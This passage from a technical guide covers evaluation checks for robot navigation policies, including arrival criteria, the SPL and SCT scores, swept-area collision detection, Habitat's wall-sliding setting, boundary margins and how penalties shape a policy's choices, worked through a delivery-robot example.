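The check should therefore store the distance as well as the pass/fail result. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots, reports a signed margin, positive for a success and negative for a failure. In one of its examples, a robot arm must place mugs on plates with less than 30 mm of horizontal error. All five failures of one policy were within 4 mm of the threshold, so a slightly looser rule could have given it a perfect score. For the delivery robot, the margin is 0.20 m minus the final distance, so stopping 0.6 m short of the goal gives a margin of −0.40 m.

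### Heading and view

A robot that only has to reach a position needs no heading condition. The delivery robot, for example, is round and can deliver its parcel facing any direction. If its parcel drawer opened on only one side, the check would need a maximum angle between the drawer and the recipient.

Searching for an object is different, because the robot may have to see what it has found. Batra and colleagues combine four conditions:

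- Intentionality: the robot issues a STOP action.
- Validity: it is somewhere that a robot of its size can be.
- Proximity: it is within the radius of the object's surface.
- Visibility: the object is in its camera's view, with at least one pixel as a lenient start.

They also allow a weaker form of the last condition, called oracle visibility. The robot passes if it could see the object by turning or tilting its camera on the spot, even if it is facing away. This suits a test of path finding, while requiring the object to be in view also tests whether the robot can aim its camera.

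### Why the robot must declare that it has arrived

Anderson and colleagues require the policy to declare that it has finished by taking an action called DONE (other researchers call it STOP). The check uses the robot's position at that moment, and an episode without DONE is a failure. Some early tests instead ended an episode successfully as soon as the robot came close enough to the goal. Anderson and colleagues recommend against this because a robot that drives past the goal by chance then scores the same as one that recognises it.

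Suppose the delivery robot rounds the wall, drives over the goal at full speed, and hits the south wall of the room about 4 s later. If the episode ends as soon as the robot enters the goal radius, the log shows an arrival and no crash.

Checking the final position without requiring DONE can also count lucky episodes as successes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on 50 sets of written directions in simulated buildings. The model ended within 3 m of the goal in 26 episodes, a success rate of 52%. In eight of those, it had run out of actions. In one of the eight, it was 0.68 m from the goal and its last decision was still to move forwards. Only 18 episodes, or 36%, ended inside the radius with a stop that the surrounding software accepted. That software applied its own checks, so the 36% does not measure the model's judgement alone.

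Like a crash, DONE lets the policy escape a time penalty. Yokoyama and colleagues subtract 0.01 from the reward at every step, so a policy that cannot yet find the goal loses 5 if it searches for the full 500 steps, but almost nothing if it stops at once. They therefore also reward progress towards the goal while the policy is learning to reach it.

A physical robot cannot stop instantly. At top speed, the delivery robot travels 0.10 m during its delay and another 0.25 m while braking. If it issues DONE at full speed as it enters the 0.20 m circle, on a line that passes 0.15 m from the goal, it stops 0.26 m from the goal. This run passes if the check measures the distance when the robot issues DONE, but fails if the check waits until the robot is at rest. Failure is the correct result if somebody has to pick up the parcel.

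### An arrival timer instead of DONE

Some policies have no DONE action. Yang and colleagues' policy, for example, outputs only short paths, so they use a timer during training to determine when the robot has arrived. The timer starts when the robot is within 0.5 m of the goal and moving at less than 0.25 m/s, and after 4 s the robot counts as arrived. A robot that crosses the goal at its top speed of 0.5 m/s never starts the timer. The success rate that Yang and colleagues report requires only that the robot come within 0.5 m of the goal.

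A robot can narrowly pass this check without stopping. The circle is 1 m wide, so a robot that crosses the middle at just under the 0.25 m/s limit takes slightly more than 4 s and is still inside when the time is up. Anyone who copies the timer should also decide whether it restarts when the robot leaves the circle or speeds up. A safer check for the delivery robot would require it to keep its distance below 0.20 m and its speed below 0.05 m/s for a full 2 s, during which it could move at most 0.10 m.

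A timer cannot tell a robot that has finished from one that has broken down on the right spot. The delivery robot also needs a signal to release the parcel, and DONE can provide it. Its arrival check is therefore:

An episode passes the arrival check if the policy issues DONE, the robot comes to rest (speed below 0.01 m/s), and its centre is then less than 0.20 m from the goal by shortest-path distance. Heading does not matter. An episode without DONE fails.

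### Oracle success

Oracle success counts an episode as a success if the robot was ever inside the success radius, as though an oracle had told it when to stop. *GaussFly* (2026) reports it for a drone policy, with a radius of 0.5 m. Oracle success is too generous to serve as an arrival check, but comparing it with the success rate helps explain failures.

In *C²Nav* (2026), a system for following written directions entered the radius (oracle success) in 41 of 100 episodes and succeeded in 31. Removing one component raised oracle success to 43 but lowered success to 26, so a team that chose between the two versions by oracle success would have kept the worse one.

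*StopWatch* (2026) investigates the cause of such a gap. A policy trained by imitation to find objects came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of episodes with unfamiliar kinds of object, but succeeded in only 52%. Each demonstration contains many movements but only one stop, so the policy had far fewer examples of stopping to learn from. When the researchers told the same policy at each step whether the goal was in view and how far away it was, success rose to 89%, and failures after reaching the goal fell from 24% of episodes to 5%. The policy therefore reached the goal in 94% of episodes, up from 76%, so the extra information also helped it get there.

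The gap doesn't capture early stops, because the policy never enters the radius. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports the two errors separately. With a 3 m radius, 8.9% of episodes passed near the goal and failed, while 34.0% stopped without having been near it at any decision point. Most of these early stops were far from the goal, since 32.4% of all episodes stopped more than 5 m away. In one training run, replacing the policy's own stop decision with a perfect one raised success from 53.6% to 72.5%. That gain is larger than the share of episodes that passed near the goal and failed, because a perfect stop decision also keeps the robot driving when it would have stopped too early.

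Oracle success also doesn't record when or why the robot was near the goal. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) describes a run in which the robot entered the success radius, kept going, and stopped at a fire extinguisher beside a doorway 12.3 m from the goal. The model had probably matched the wrong place to a landmark in the directions.

In Guo and colleagues' ordered tests, a robot visits several objects in turn, and each target counts as reached the first time the robot passes within 1.0 m of it. The robot declares only that the whole task is finished. In their single-object tests, a robot that passes the target and moves away fails, so the two sets of success rates measure different things.

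### A right answer without arriving

If a designer skips the arrival check and tests only the result that arrival was supposed to produce, the test can miss that the agent never arrived. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) show this in *Answering Without Arriving* for embodied question answering, in which an agent moves through a building and then answers questions about it, such as which room contained the kettle. Their test has 200 episodes in simulated houses and 800 multiple-choice questions. The agent has arrived only if the particular target object is within 1.5 m and fills at least 0.5% of the camera image.

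The agent, controlled by a model that interprets images and text, reached none of its 200 targets. It travelled 1.03 m on average, and 172 episodes ended because it got stuck. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model answered 45.4% correctly when given only the question, the choices and the name of the target room, without images. Random guessing would give about 33%. Many answers were therefore predictable from the wording or from what houses are usually like.

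When Garg and colleagues replayed a correct route and gave the model images from it, accuracy rose to 57.4%. This suggests that arriving helps, but the replay also selected the relevant images for each question. For questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, counting the supplied images gave the right answer 59.5% of the time.

The complete failure to arrive may partly reflect the test's rules, which ended an episode after eight consecutive steps without a change of position, even if the agent was turning to look around. The main finding holds either way, because a score based on answers alone would have hidden the failure. A check on the delivery robot has the same problem if it records only that somebody collected the parcel, since a passer-by may have carried it round the wall.

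### Scoring the route with SPL

Arrival is a yes or no, and says nothing about how far the robot drove to get there. Anderson and colleagues recommend success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the main score for a set of N episodes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the shortest-path distance from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path driven. If the delivery robot drives 10 m on its 8 m route and arrives, it scores 8/10 = 0.8. If it drives the same path but fails the arrival check, it scores 0.

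SPL mixes reliability with efficiency. A policy that arrives in half its runs, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always arrives but drives twice as far as necessary. The success rate should therefore appear beside SPL. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency of the successful runs. In Yang and colleagues' results, this efficiency fell from about 96% to 92% even though the success rate rose, perhaps because the improved policy also solved harder episodes that needed detours.

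The maximum in the formula keeps a run from scoring above 1 when the robot stops just short of the goal. With a large radius, it also lets a run with wasted driving score 1. If the delivery robot could stop 3 m short, it would need to drive only 5 m, but it could wander for another 3 m and still score 1. For object search, Batra and colleagues show how to avoid this by measuring the shortest path to the nearest point where the robot would pass the arrival check.

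SPL also depends on route length. A 1 m detour lowers the score to 0.89 on an 8 m route and to 0.67 on a 2 m route, so scores from tests with different distances are not comparable. Batra and colleagues warn that SPL varies a lot when a robot tends to stop near the edge of the radius, because nearly identical runs then score either high or zero.

Time has no effect on SPL. The delivery robot scores 1 on the shortest route whether it takes 16 s or drives at 0.1 m/s and takes 80 s. Turning on the spot adds no path length, so a robot can spin at every corner without lowering its score.

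SPL also doesn't measure safety. The 8 m route scores 1 even though it leaves no clearance at the tip of the wall. A route that keeps the robot's edge 0.5 m from the tip is about 9.1 m long and scores 0.88. A designer who picks the policy with the highest SPL may therefore pick the one that passes closest to the wall.

### Scoring the time with SCT

Yokoyama and colleagues propose success weighted by completion time, or SCT, which replaces the two path lengths with times:

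SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

where C is the time the robot took and T is the shortest time in which a robot with its dynamics could reach the goal. "Dynamics" here means its top speed, how fast it can turn and whether it can turn while driving. T also depends on which way the robot faces at the start. Since no simple formula gives T in a room with obstacles, they estimate it with a search program that joins many short arcs into a fast route.

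For the delivery robot, T is about 17 s if it speeds up as quickly as it brakes, starts facing along its route, and does not slow down for the bend. A run that takes 25 s scores 0.68. A run that follows the shortest route but pauses for 17 s scores 0.5, although its SPL is 1.

Yokoyama and colleagues compared robots that must stop before they turn with robots that can drive in curves. All had the same top speed and turning rate, and the same T for each episode. In simulation, on the episodes that every version completed, the curving robots scored about 0.88 to 0.94 on SCT, against 0.72 for those that stopped to turn. The curving robots had a lower SPL, at about 0.90 to 0.92 against 0.95, because curves are longer than sharp corners.

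The ranking also reversed on a physical robot in an apartment. The version that could drive in curves took 48 s on average and the other took 74 s, yet SPL was 0.89 for the faster version and 0.91 for the slower. SCT was 0.57 for the faster version and 0.37 for the slower. The robot test had only twelve runs on two routes, so it is weak evidence of the size of the difference, but its direction matches the simulated results.

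The choice of score also affects which reward to use. A reward for progress along the shortest path encourages the tight turns that SPL favours. When Yokoyama and colleagues gradually removed that reward during training, the SCT of one robot that moved in curves rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and its success rate from 93% to 99%. Results barely changed for the robots that stopped to turn, since their shortest and fastest routes are similar.

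SCT depends on an accurate estimate of T. If the robot model overestimates how fast the robot can turn, every run looks slow. Like SPL, SCT doesn't measure contact or clearance, and a fast route may pass as close to the wall as a short one.

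## Write the collision check

The collision check takes the trajectory and a map of the obstacles and determines whether the robot hit anything. It should also store how close the robot came to each obstacle and how fast it was moving at any contact, because two failed runs can differ greatly in how much harm they would do.

### What counts as a collision

Contact means the robot's body touches something. A physical robot detects it with a bump or force sensor, and some simulators calculate it from the forces between bodies. An overlap check instead compares the outlines of the robot and the obstacle and reports a collision if they intersect. For the delivery robot, the outlines intersect when its centre is less than 0.20 m from a wall. A clearance limit is stricter and fails a robot that comes too close, even if it touches nothing.

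*RVN-Bench* uses a simplified overlap check. Like the test by Pham and colleagues, it registers a collision when the simulator cuts a forward move short. Its map of the free floor accounts for the robot's size by leaving out a strip as wide as the robot's radius along every obstacle. The benchmark logs a light touch and a hard crash the same way.

The outlines have to match the real bodies, including the parts that the robot's sensors miss. Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, trained a wheeled robot that detects people with a laser scanner at ankle height. At that height the laser hits the shins but passes above the shoes, which stick out 20 to 30 cm in front of the ankle. Their simulator bases the policy's laser readings on two small discs per person, one for each leg. It tests for collisions against a rectangle 0.3 m long for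 each shoe, because a check based on the laser readings would miss a robot driving over someone's toes.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) uses a simpler outline. A simulated robot arm reaches past two pillars, and the check tests only whether a single point at the arm's tip is inside a pillar. If the forearm swung through a pillar while the tip stayed clear, the check would miss the collision.

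Tests also differ in how much contact they allow. In *RVN-Bench*, any collision ends the episode as a failure. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) allowed a physical robot up to 40 collisions per episode. They set the limit to protect the robot, and found that a robot that exceeded it was usually stuck. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) kept the same limit in simulation in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*. Their episodes last at most 200 steps, so a robot could collide on a fifth of its steps and still succeed.

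*FLUX* (Gong, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a "Collision Count", which is the number of times the robot comes within 0.45 m of a person, whether or not they touch. The distance comes from research on personal space, and the paper describes the count as a proxy for the risk of a physical collision. The count does not include walls.

The table applies these definitions to two runs of the delivery robot. In one, it brushes the tip of the wall once and then arrives. In the other, it passes a person with a gap of 0.10 m between their edges and then arrives.

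| Definition | Brushes the wall once | Passes a person with a 0.10 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| *RVN-Bench* | failure, episode ends | success |
| Kadian and colleagues, Truong and colleagues | success | success |
| Vaglio and colleagues | failure, episode ends | success |
| Gong and colleagues | success, nothing counted | success, perhaps with one "collision" |

The "perhaps" in the last row depends on whether the distance is measured between edges or centres. The edges are 0.10 m apart, which is well inside the 0.45 m limit. If the person is a disc of radius 0.25 m, the centres are 0.55 m apart, which is outside the limit. This robot and this person are already touching when their centres are 0.45 m apart. A clearance limit therefore has to specify which two points the distance is measured between. Edge to edge is the safer choice because the limit keeps its meaning when the robot's size changes.

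### Why to record clearance as well

Two policies can have the same collision rate while one of them passes much closer to the obstacles. Hao trained one set of policies with a penalty for collisions only, and another with an added penalty that started when the arm's tip was 8 cm from a pillar and grew as it got closer. The policies did not observe the pillars, but they could learn the pillars' usual positions from experience because the layout never changed.

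With pillars of the radius used in training, 3 cm, the policies with the proximity penalty reached the goal without a collision in 94.3% of episodes and those without it in 92.5%, a difference that chance could explain. But their smallest clearance averaged 47.9 mm with the penalty and 9.6 mm without it. When Hao widened the pillars to a radius of 5.5 cm without retraining, the policies with the penalty still reached the goal without a collision in 89.4% of episodes, while the others did so in only 9.5%.

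A contact penalty is the same at every distance outside the obstacle, so a policy that is also penalized for each step has a reason to cut the corner as closely as it can. Making the contact penalty larger helped little. When Hao raised it 25-fold, only one of ten policies still succeeded safely in at least half of its episodes at the widest radius, and at 50-fold only two of ten did. All 30 policies trained with a proximity penalty met that standard, though their paths were about 19% longer and they arrived somewhat less often at the end of training. This is one simulated task, and the margin was a fixed buffer that would fail against a large enough pillar. Still, a designer who recorded clearance could have predicted which policies would fail before anyone moved or widened the obstacle.

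If the delivery robot keeps its edge 0.10 m from the wall's tip, its shortest route lengthens from 8.0 m to 8.2 m, so the best possible SPL falls only to 0.97.

The clearance limit should also exceed the tracking system's error. Kadian and colleagues compared their robot's laser-based position estimates with tape measurements in 45 tests and found an average error of about 7 cm. With that system, the robot could be touching an obstacle when the recorded gap is 5 cm. A physical test therefore needs a bump sensor to detect contact, even if it uses the tracked position to check clearance.

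A robot that drives towards a person needs a gap that depends on its speed. At speed v, the delivery robot travels 0.2v during its delay and v² while braking, so it needs

gap ahead > 0.2v + v²

to stop in time for somebody who is standing still. This gives 0.35 m at top speed and 0.08 m at 0.2 m/s. Passing a person at 0.08 m may be physically safe but is still unpleasant, so a fixed minimum should apply at low speeds.

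### Check the path between samples

A check that tests only the recorded positions can miss a collision between them. Suppose a drone of radius 0.20 m flies at 10 m/s and the check runs ten times a second, so the drone moves 1 m between checks. If it flies straight at the centre of a pole of radius 0.05 m, the two overlap for only 0.5 m of the flight, and the check misses half of such crashes. Off-centre hits overlap for a shorter distance. Averaged over all straight lines that hit the pole, the check misses about 61% of collisions.

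The delivery robot moves only 5 cm between actions and overlaps the thin wall for 0.40 m as it drives through, so a check at every step always detects a crossing. It can miss only a brush against the wall's tip, up to 1.6 mm deep. But if the log stores just one position per second to save space, the robot moves 0.5 m between records, and a check run on the log misses about one in five straight crossings.

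The same error can affect careful experiments. Hao's arm moves up to 5 cm per action past pillars 6 cm across. If the check runs once per action, the arm's tip could cut up to 13 mm into the edge of a pillar between checks. That is more than the 9.6 mm average clearance of the policies without the proximity penalty.

The remedy is to test the whole area that the robot sweeps from one sample to the next. For a disc that moves in a straight line, this area is a strip with rounded ends, and the test is short. The robot has collided if

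min D((1 − λ)pₜ₋₁ + λpₜ) < r, taken over all λ from 0 to 1

where pₜ₋₁ and pₜ are two successive positions of its centre, D(x) is the distance from a point x to the nearest obstacle, and r is the robot's radius. In words, the check finds the smallest distance between the obstacle and the line segment that joins the two positions, and compares it with the radius.

Three details need care:

- **Curves.** A robot that turns leaves the straight line between samples. When the delivery robot rounds the wall's tip as tightly as it can, the difference is about 1.6 mm per step, so adding 2 mm to its radius covers it.
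- **People.** A person also moves between samples. The check should subtract the person's position from the robot's at both ends of the step and apply the same test to the difference. With a person who walks towards the robot at 1.1 m/s, the gap closes by 16 cm per step.
- **Corners.** A rectangular robot can hit something by turning on the spot. The check has to divide the turn into small angles and test the outline at each one.

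Sampling more often also works, but it takes more computation. To catch every hit on the pole deeper than 1 cm, the check on the drone would have to run about 71 times a second.

### Who caused the collision

A robot waiting in a corridor can still be in a collision if somebody walks into it. Counting this the same as a full-speed crash would penalise the robot for behaving well, so some tests separate the two.

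Vaglio and colleagues call a collision with a person active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is within 1.5 m and no more than 45° to either side of the robot's heading. Every other collision with a person is passive. During training, the robot loses 50 points for an active collision and 3.5 for a passive one, and both end the episode. They reason that in an active collision the robot could have seen the person and stopped.

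This rule excuses some collisions that the robot causes. If the delivery robot drives at 0.5 m/s and touches a person 60° to one side of its heading, it is closing in on that person at 0.25 m/s, yet the rule counts the collision as passive. The penalties make this problem more serious. The robot loses 9 points if it runs out of time, so a late robot can lose fewer points by brushing against somebody from the side than by failing to arrive.

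The rule can also classify an unavoidable collision as the robot's fault. The delivery robot needs 1.2 s to stop from top speed. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.2 m in front of it, the rule counts the collision as active, even though the robot had no chance to yield.

A fairer rule for the delivery robot uses its velocity towards the point of contact. If this exceeds 0.05 m/s, the robot helped cause the collision. A second label marks whether the person had been in the robot's path, and within range of its sensors, for at least 1.2 s. If not, the fault may lie in how fast the robot drives past doorways, which the designer can still change.

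Benchmarks for self-driving cars have similar rules. nuPlan, which uses recordings of city traffic, and NAVSIM, which builds on nuPlan's data, count only collisions where the tested car is at fault. Under nuPlan's rules, the car is at fault if it runs into a stopped vehicle or hits something with its front. A side impact counts against it only if it was straddling lanes or had left the road. Being hit from behind does not count. This is partly because traffic replayed from a recording cannot brake for a car that behaves differently from the original one.

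The behaviour of simulated people affects the count in the same way. Vaglio and colleagues train their policy among people who do not notice the robot, so it must do all the avoiding, but evaluate it among people who react. Collision rates from the two settings are not comparable, even for the same policy.

The check should add a fault label to each collision and keep the collision in the record even when the robot didn't cause it. A robot that stops in every doorway may cause no collisions under these rules, but people could still walk into it repeatedly.

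### How hard it was

The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so the speed at contact is a good indicator of the damage. If the delivery robot drives towards the wall at top speed and gives the brake command when its edge is 0.34 m away, 1 cm less than it needs to stop, it touches the wall at 0.10 m/s, with 4% of the energy it had at top speed. If it gives the command at 0.25 m, it hits at 0.32 m/s, with 40% of the energy. At 0.10 m or less, it hits at full speed.

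These runs all fail, but they need different fixes. The first needs a slightly larger margin, while the last suggests that the policy did not detect the wall.

Many simulators stop the robot when it touches something, so the speed recorded at the moment of contact is zero. The check should use the speed from the previous step. If the robot collides with a moving person, the check should use the speed at which the two approach each other. A person who walks into the stationary robot at 1.1 m/s hits it at more than twice the robot's top speed, so a collision that is not the robot's fault may be harder than one the robot causes.

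Force is a better measure of injury than speed, since a padded bumper reduces the force of an impact at the same speed. Measuring force requires a sensor on the physical robot or a simulator that models how the bodies deform.

### How to count collisions

The same driving can produce very different collision rates per run, depending on the length of the route. In *RVN-Bench*, a robot has to reach up to 32 goals in a row, each 4 to 8 m from the last. The best policy has 3.6 collisions per kilometre in unfamiliar buildings and reaches 20.8 goals per episode on average. If the goals are about 6 m apart, it drives roughly 125 m per episode, so about 45% of its episodes end in a collision. On the delivery robot's 8 m route, the same rate per kilometre would mean a collision in about 3% of runs.

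The share of episodes with a collision is the easiest figure to interpret when all the routes are alike, because it measures how often a delivery goes wrong. Collisions per kilometre can be compared across tests with different route lengths. But this rate also falls if the robot takes a long detour through an empty corridor, and a robot that never moves records no collisions.

Neither figure shows how long a contact lasts. If the delivery robot scrapes along the wall for 3 s, the log contains 30 steps with contact. A check that counts steps records 30 collisions, while a check that counts events records one. Three short bumps would look less serious than the scrape if the check counts steps, and more serious if it counts events. The check should therefore store both the number of events and the total time in contact, with a rule for when one event ends and the next begins.

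A collision figure also needs a consistent unit. Gong and colleagues report a Collision Count of 16 for their policy in crowds of 10 to 15 people. They define this as an average number per episode but discuss it as a percentage. The average closest approach to a person was 4.0 m, which is more consistent with close approaches in 16% of episodes than with 16 in each episode.

### End the episode or let it continue

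Ending the episode at the first collision gives a clear result and, on a physical robot, limits the damage. But the log then cannot show whether the robot would have backed away and recovered or pushed against the wall until time ran out.

Ending the episode at a collision during training can teach the policy to collide. When Hao tried this in preliminary runs, the policy without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in 100% of its training episodes. A likely cause is that the distance penalty gave the arm an incentive to crash early. The arm could lose more than 5 points from distance and step penalties over a full 100-step episode, but it would lose only 0.2 for a collision.

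Termination does not always have this effect. *RVN-Bench* ends every episode at the first collision, yet its best policy, trained with a reward for progress instead of a penalty for distance, reaches the first goal in 92.8% of test episodes. Hao mentions the failed runs only to explain a design choice, so they are a warning about one combination of reward and termination rule.

Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars and applied the penalty for each step inside one. This solved the learning problem but made the ordinary success rate useless, because a policy could collide in 80% of its episodes and still reach the goal almost every time. Hao therefore sorted episodes into four groups by whether the arm reached the goal and whether it collided, and used the share that reached the goal without a collision as the main score.

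Training and evaluation can use different rules for when an episode ends. In training, a designer can choose whichever rule helps the policy learn, as long as the check treats contact the same way throughout. In simulation, it is best to mark the run as failed at the first contact but keep recording until the episode would normally end, so the log shows what the policy does afterward. A physical run should stop as soon as the robot touches a person.

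The delivery robot's collision check is therefore:

An episode passes the collision check if the area that the robot's disc sweeps, with 2 mm added to its radius, never overlaps a wall, an object or a person. For each contact, the check records its time and duration, the approach speed one step earlier, and whether the robot was moving towards the point of contact. Contacts less than 0.5 s apart count as one. An episode fails a separate clearance check if the robot's edge comes within 0.10 m of a wall or object, or if the gap to a person ahead is shorter than the robot's stopping distance.

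### Sliding along walls in Habitat

Even a good collision check gives misleading results if the simulator handles contact unrealistically. The best-documented case is Habitat, a widely used simulator of indoor spaces, which by default let a robot slide along a wall instead of stopping.

Kadian and colleagues tested whether a policy that does better in Habitat also does better on a physical robot. They put cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 m by 10 m room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout to make a simulated copy. They ran nine policies on the same drives in the real and simulated rooms. The policies differed in their input (colour images, measured depth, or depth estimated from the images) and in the simulator settings used to train them. The physical tests took 405 runs and about 40 hours.

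With the simulator set up much as it was for the 2019 Habitat Challenge, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run. On the physical robot, their success rates varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation. For SPL, the correlation was 0.60, and in nine of the 36 pairs of policies, the one that scored higher in simulation scored lower in reality.

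In Habitat, a simulated robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to get round obstacles. Habitat also measured the distance driven as a straight line between the robot's positions before and after each action. Near a corner, this line could pass through the wall, so the measured path could be shorter than the shortest possible route. The physical robot had bump sensors that stopped it at the first touch, so the same behaviour left it stuck.

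Kadian and colleagues changed Habitat so that a robot stops when it hits something instead of sliding along it. They tested eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, with sliding on and off, to see which combination best predicted the physical results. The best combination had sliding off and no random error. The original setup also had no random error, so turning sliding off accounts for the whole improvement. The correlation between simulated and physical results rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.60 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five.

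With sliding on, three of the policies had nearly the same SPL in the simulated room (0.81, 0.80 and 0.80), so a designer would have had no reason to prefer any of them. On the physical robot, they scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. With sliding off, their simulated scores were 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44, which is the same order as on the robot. The first policy had trained without sliding and the other two with it.

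Nine policies in one room are a small sample, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Simulated collision rates can also be inaccurate even when the simulator's response to contact is realistic. In *RVN-Bench*, a policy trained on simulated drives had 31 collisions per kilometre in unfamiliar simulated buildings. The same kind of policy had 196 per kilometre on a physical robot in an office and a house. The physical test had only 20 episodes and the buildings were different, but a sixfold increase is too large for the simulated rate to be treated as a forecast.

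Researchers have known about the sliding problem since 2020, and most now turn the setting off. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) asked why a small network called FGPrompt did so well at finding the place shown in a photograph. Its reported success rate was 92%, close to that of DEBiT, a much larger system whose vision component had first learned to work out where one photograph was taken relative to another. Monaci and colleagues inspected the public code of six navigation projects and found that five turned sliding off. FGPrompt's code contained a file that would have turned it off, but nothing appeared to use that file. They ran the program and confirmed that it trained and tested with sliding on.

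The same design succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when trained and tested with sliding on, but in only 31.7% when trained and tested with sliding off. DEBiT's success rate fell only from 90.5% to 81.7%. Allowing sliding had therefore hidden most of the difference between the two designs.

Sliding during training still helped the small network. When Monaci and colleagues tested it without sliding, the version trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes, compared with 31.7% for the version trained without it. Further training without sliding raised the first version's success rate to 65.7%. The researchers suggest that a policy that stops at every wall early in training gets stuck so often that it seldom sees the goal and learns little about recognising it. DEBiT, however, did best when it trained without sliding from the start.

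A team can thus have a good reason to train with sliding, but not to test with it. Because a setting in a configuration file may have no effect, the team should read the setting from the running simulator, as Monaci and colleagues did, and then test it by driving the delivery robot into the wall at 45°. The robot should stop, and the check should record a contact. If the robot drifts north at about 0.35 m/s instead, sliding is still on.

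## Set the boundary and the step limit

The delivery robot can fail without touching anything. It might roll through an open doorway and down the stairs behind it, or drive around the room until its battery runs out. A boundary check tests whether the robot stayed in the allowed area, and a step limit limits how long it may take.

### Define the permitted region

For a wheeled robot, the permitted region is usually an area of floor or pavement. A drone needs a volume with lower and upper limits. A boundary can also limit something other than position, such as the angle of an arm's joint or the speed of a vehicle. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot with a height boundary that ended the episode if its body dropped below 0.7 m.

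Walls surround the delivery robot's room, so the collision check covers most of the edge. But suppose the east wall has an open doorway with stairs going down beyond it. The robot would hit nothing as it drove through, so the permitted region has to end at a line across the doorway.

This check is easy to leave out. He and colleagues end a training episode when the robot leaves the walkable area, but their benchmark counts a run as a success if the robot finishes less than 1 m from the goal with fewer than three collisions. Those criteria don't include staying in the walkable area, so a robot that cut across a road could still pass.

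The check should test the robot's whole outline. If it tests only the centre, the delivery robot can pass with half its body over the top stair. For a disc, the simplest method is to shrink the permitted region by 0.20 m on every side and require the centre to stay inside. A corner of a rectangular robot can cross the boundary as the robot turns, so the check has to follow all four corners. As with collisions, it should cover the movement between samples.

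Whether a brief crossing counts as a failure depends on what is beyond the boundary. Any crossing at the stairs should fail, but a designer might accept one of up to 5 cm for up to a second at a painted line around a quiet working area. The designer should fix that tolerance before training and record the depth and duration of every crossing, because a policy that has no penalty for the first 5 cm may learn to use them on every run. In a physical test, the tester should also move the line inwards by more than the tracking error.

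### Work out the margin

The delivery robot needs 0.35 m to stop from top speed, and its edge is 0.20 m in front of its centre. If it drives straight at the line, it has to start braking when its centre is still

0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55 m

away. In general, the margin for a robot of radius r that drives straight at the line is

margin = r + v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. The table shows how the margin changes with the conditions.

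| Approach | Delay | Braking | Radius | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the line, 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.25 m | 0.20 m | 0.55 m |
| Straight at the line, 0.2 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.28 m |
| 30° to the line, 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |
| Straight at the line, 0.5 m/s, brakes half as strong | 0.10 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Straight at the line, 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 1.40 m |

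The policy also selects an action only every 0.1 s. If the robot's centre is 0.59 m from the line when the policy selects an action that keeps it moving forward, the centre will be 0.54 m away at the next selection, which is too late. The robot therefore needs up to 0.05 m more room.

The test for failure should still be whether the robot crosses the line, not whether it comes closer than its margin. A robot driving parallel to the line with its centre 0.30 m away is in no danger of crossing it. But the log should record when a robot heading for the line comes closer than its margin, because from then on it can avoid crossing only by steering away.

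The delivery robot's boundary check is therefore:

An episode passes the boundary check if the area swept by the robot's disc stays within the permitted floor. For each crossing, the check records the depth, the duration and the speed at the line. It also records each time the robot comes closer to the line than its stopping distance.

### Ask what a policy forced to choose would do

He and colleagues subtract 10 when the robot leaves the walkable area and 200 when it collides with something. The collision penalty is twenty times as large, so one might expect the policy to leave the walkable area whenever it risks hitting somebody.

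But both events end the episode, so the robot also loses all the reward it could still have earned. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot when it is too late to stop. The robot can leave the pavement, for a return of −10, or squeeze past with a probability p of hitting the person. If V is the discounted reward still to come after a safe pass, squeezing past has the higher expected return when

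(1 − p)V − 200p > −10, or p < (V + 10)/(V + 200)

With no reward to come, a policy that maximised this reward function would accept up to a 5% chance of hitting a person rather than leave the pavement. But the arrival bonus of 2000 is worth about 400 at 160 steps from the goal, which raises the acceptable risk to 68%. At 40 steps, it is 88%.

No trained policy optimises its reward perfectly, and He and colleagues do not report such a test. The calculation still shows that designers can't infer how outcomes rank from their penalties alone when the outcomes also end the episode.

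One remedy is to raise the collision penalty to about 7,800, which would bring the acceptable risk at 160 steps back to 5%. Another is to let the robot return to the pavement and continue after losing the 10 points, which lowers the acceptable risk to around 2%. But the robot then gains by cutting across a road to save a single step, because arriving one step sooner is worth about 13 points when the goal is 40 steps away.

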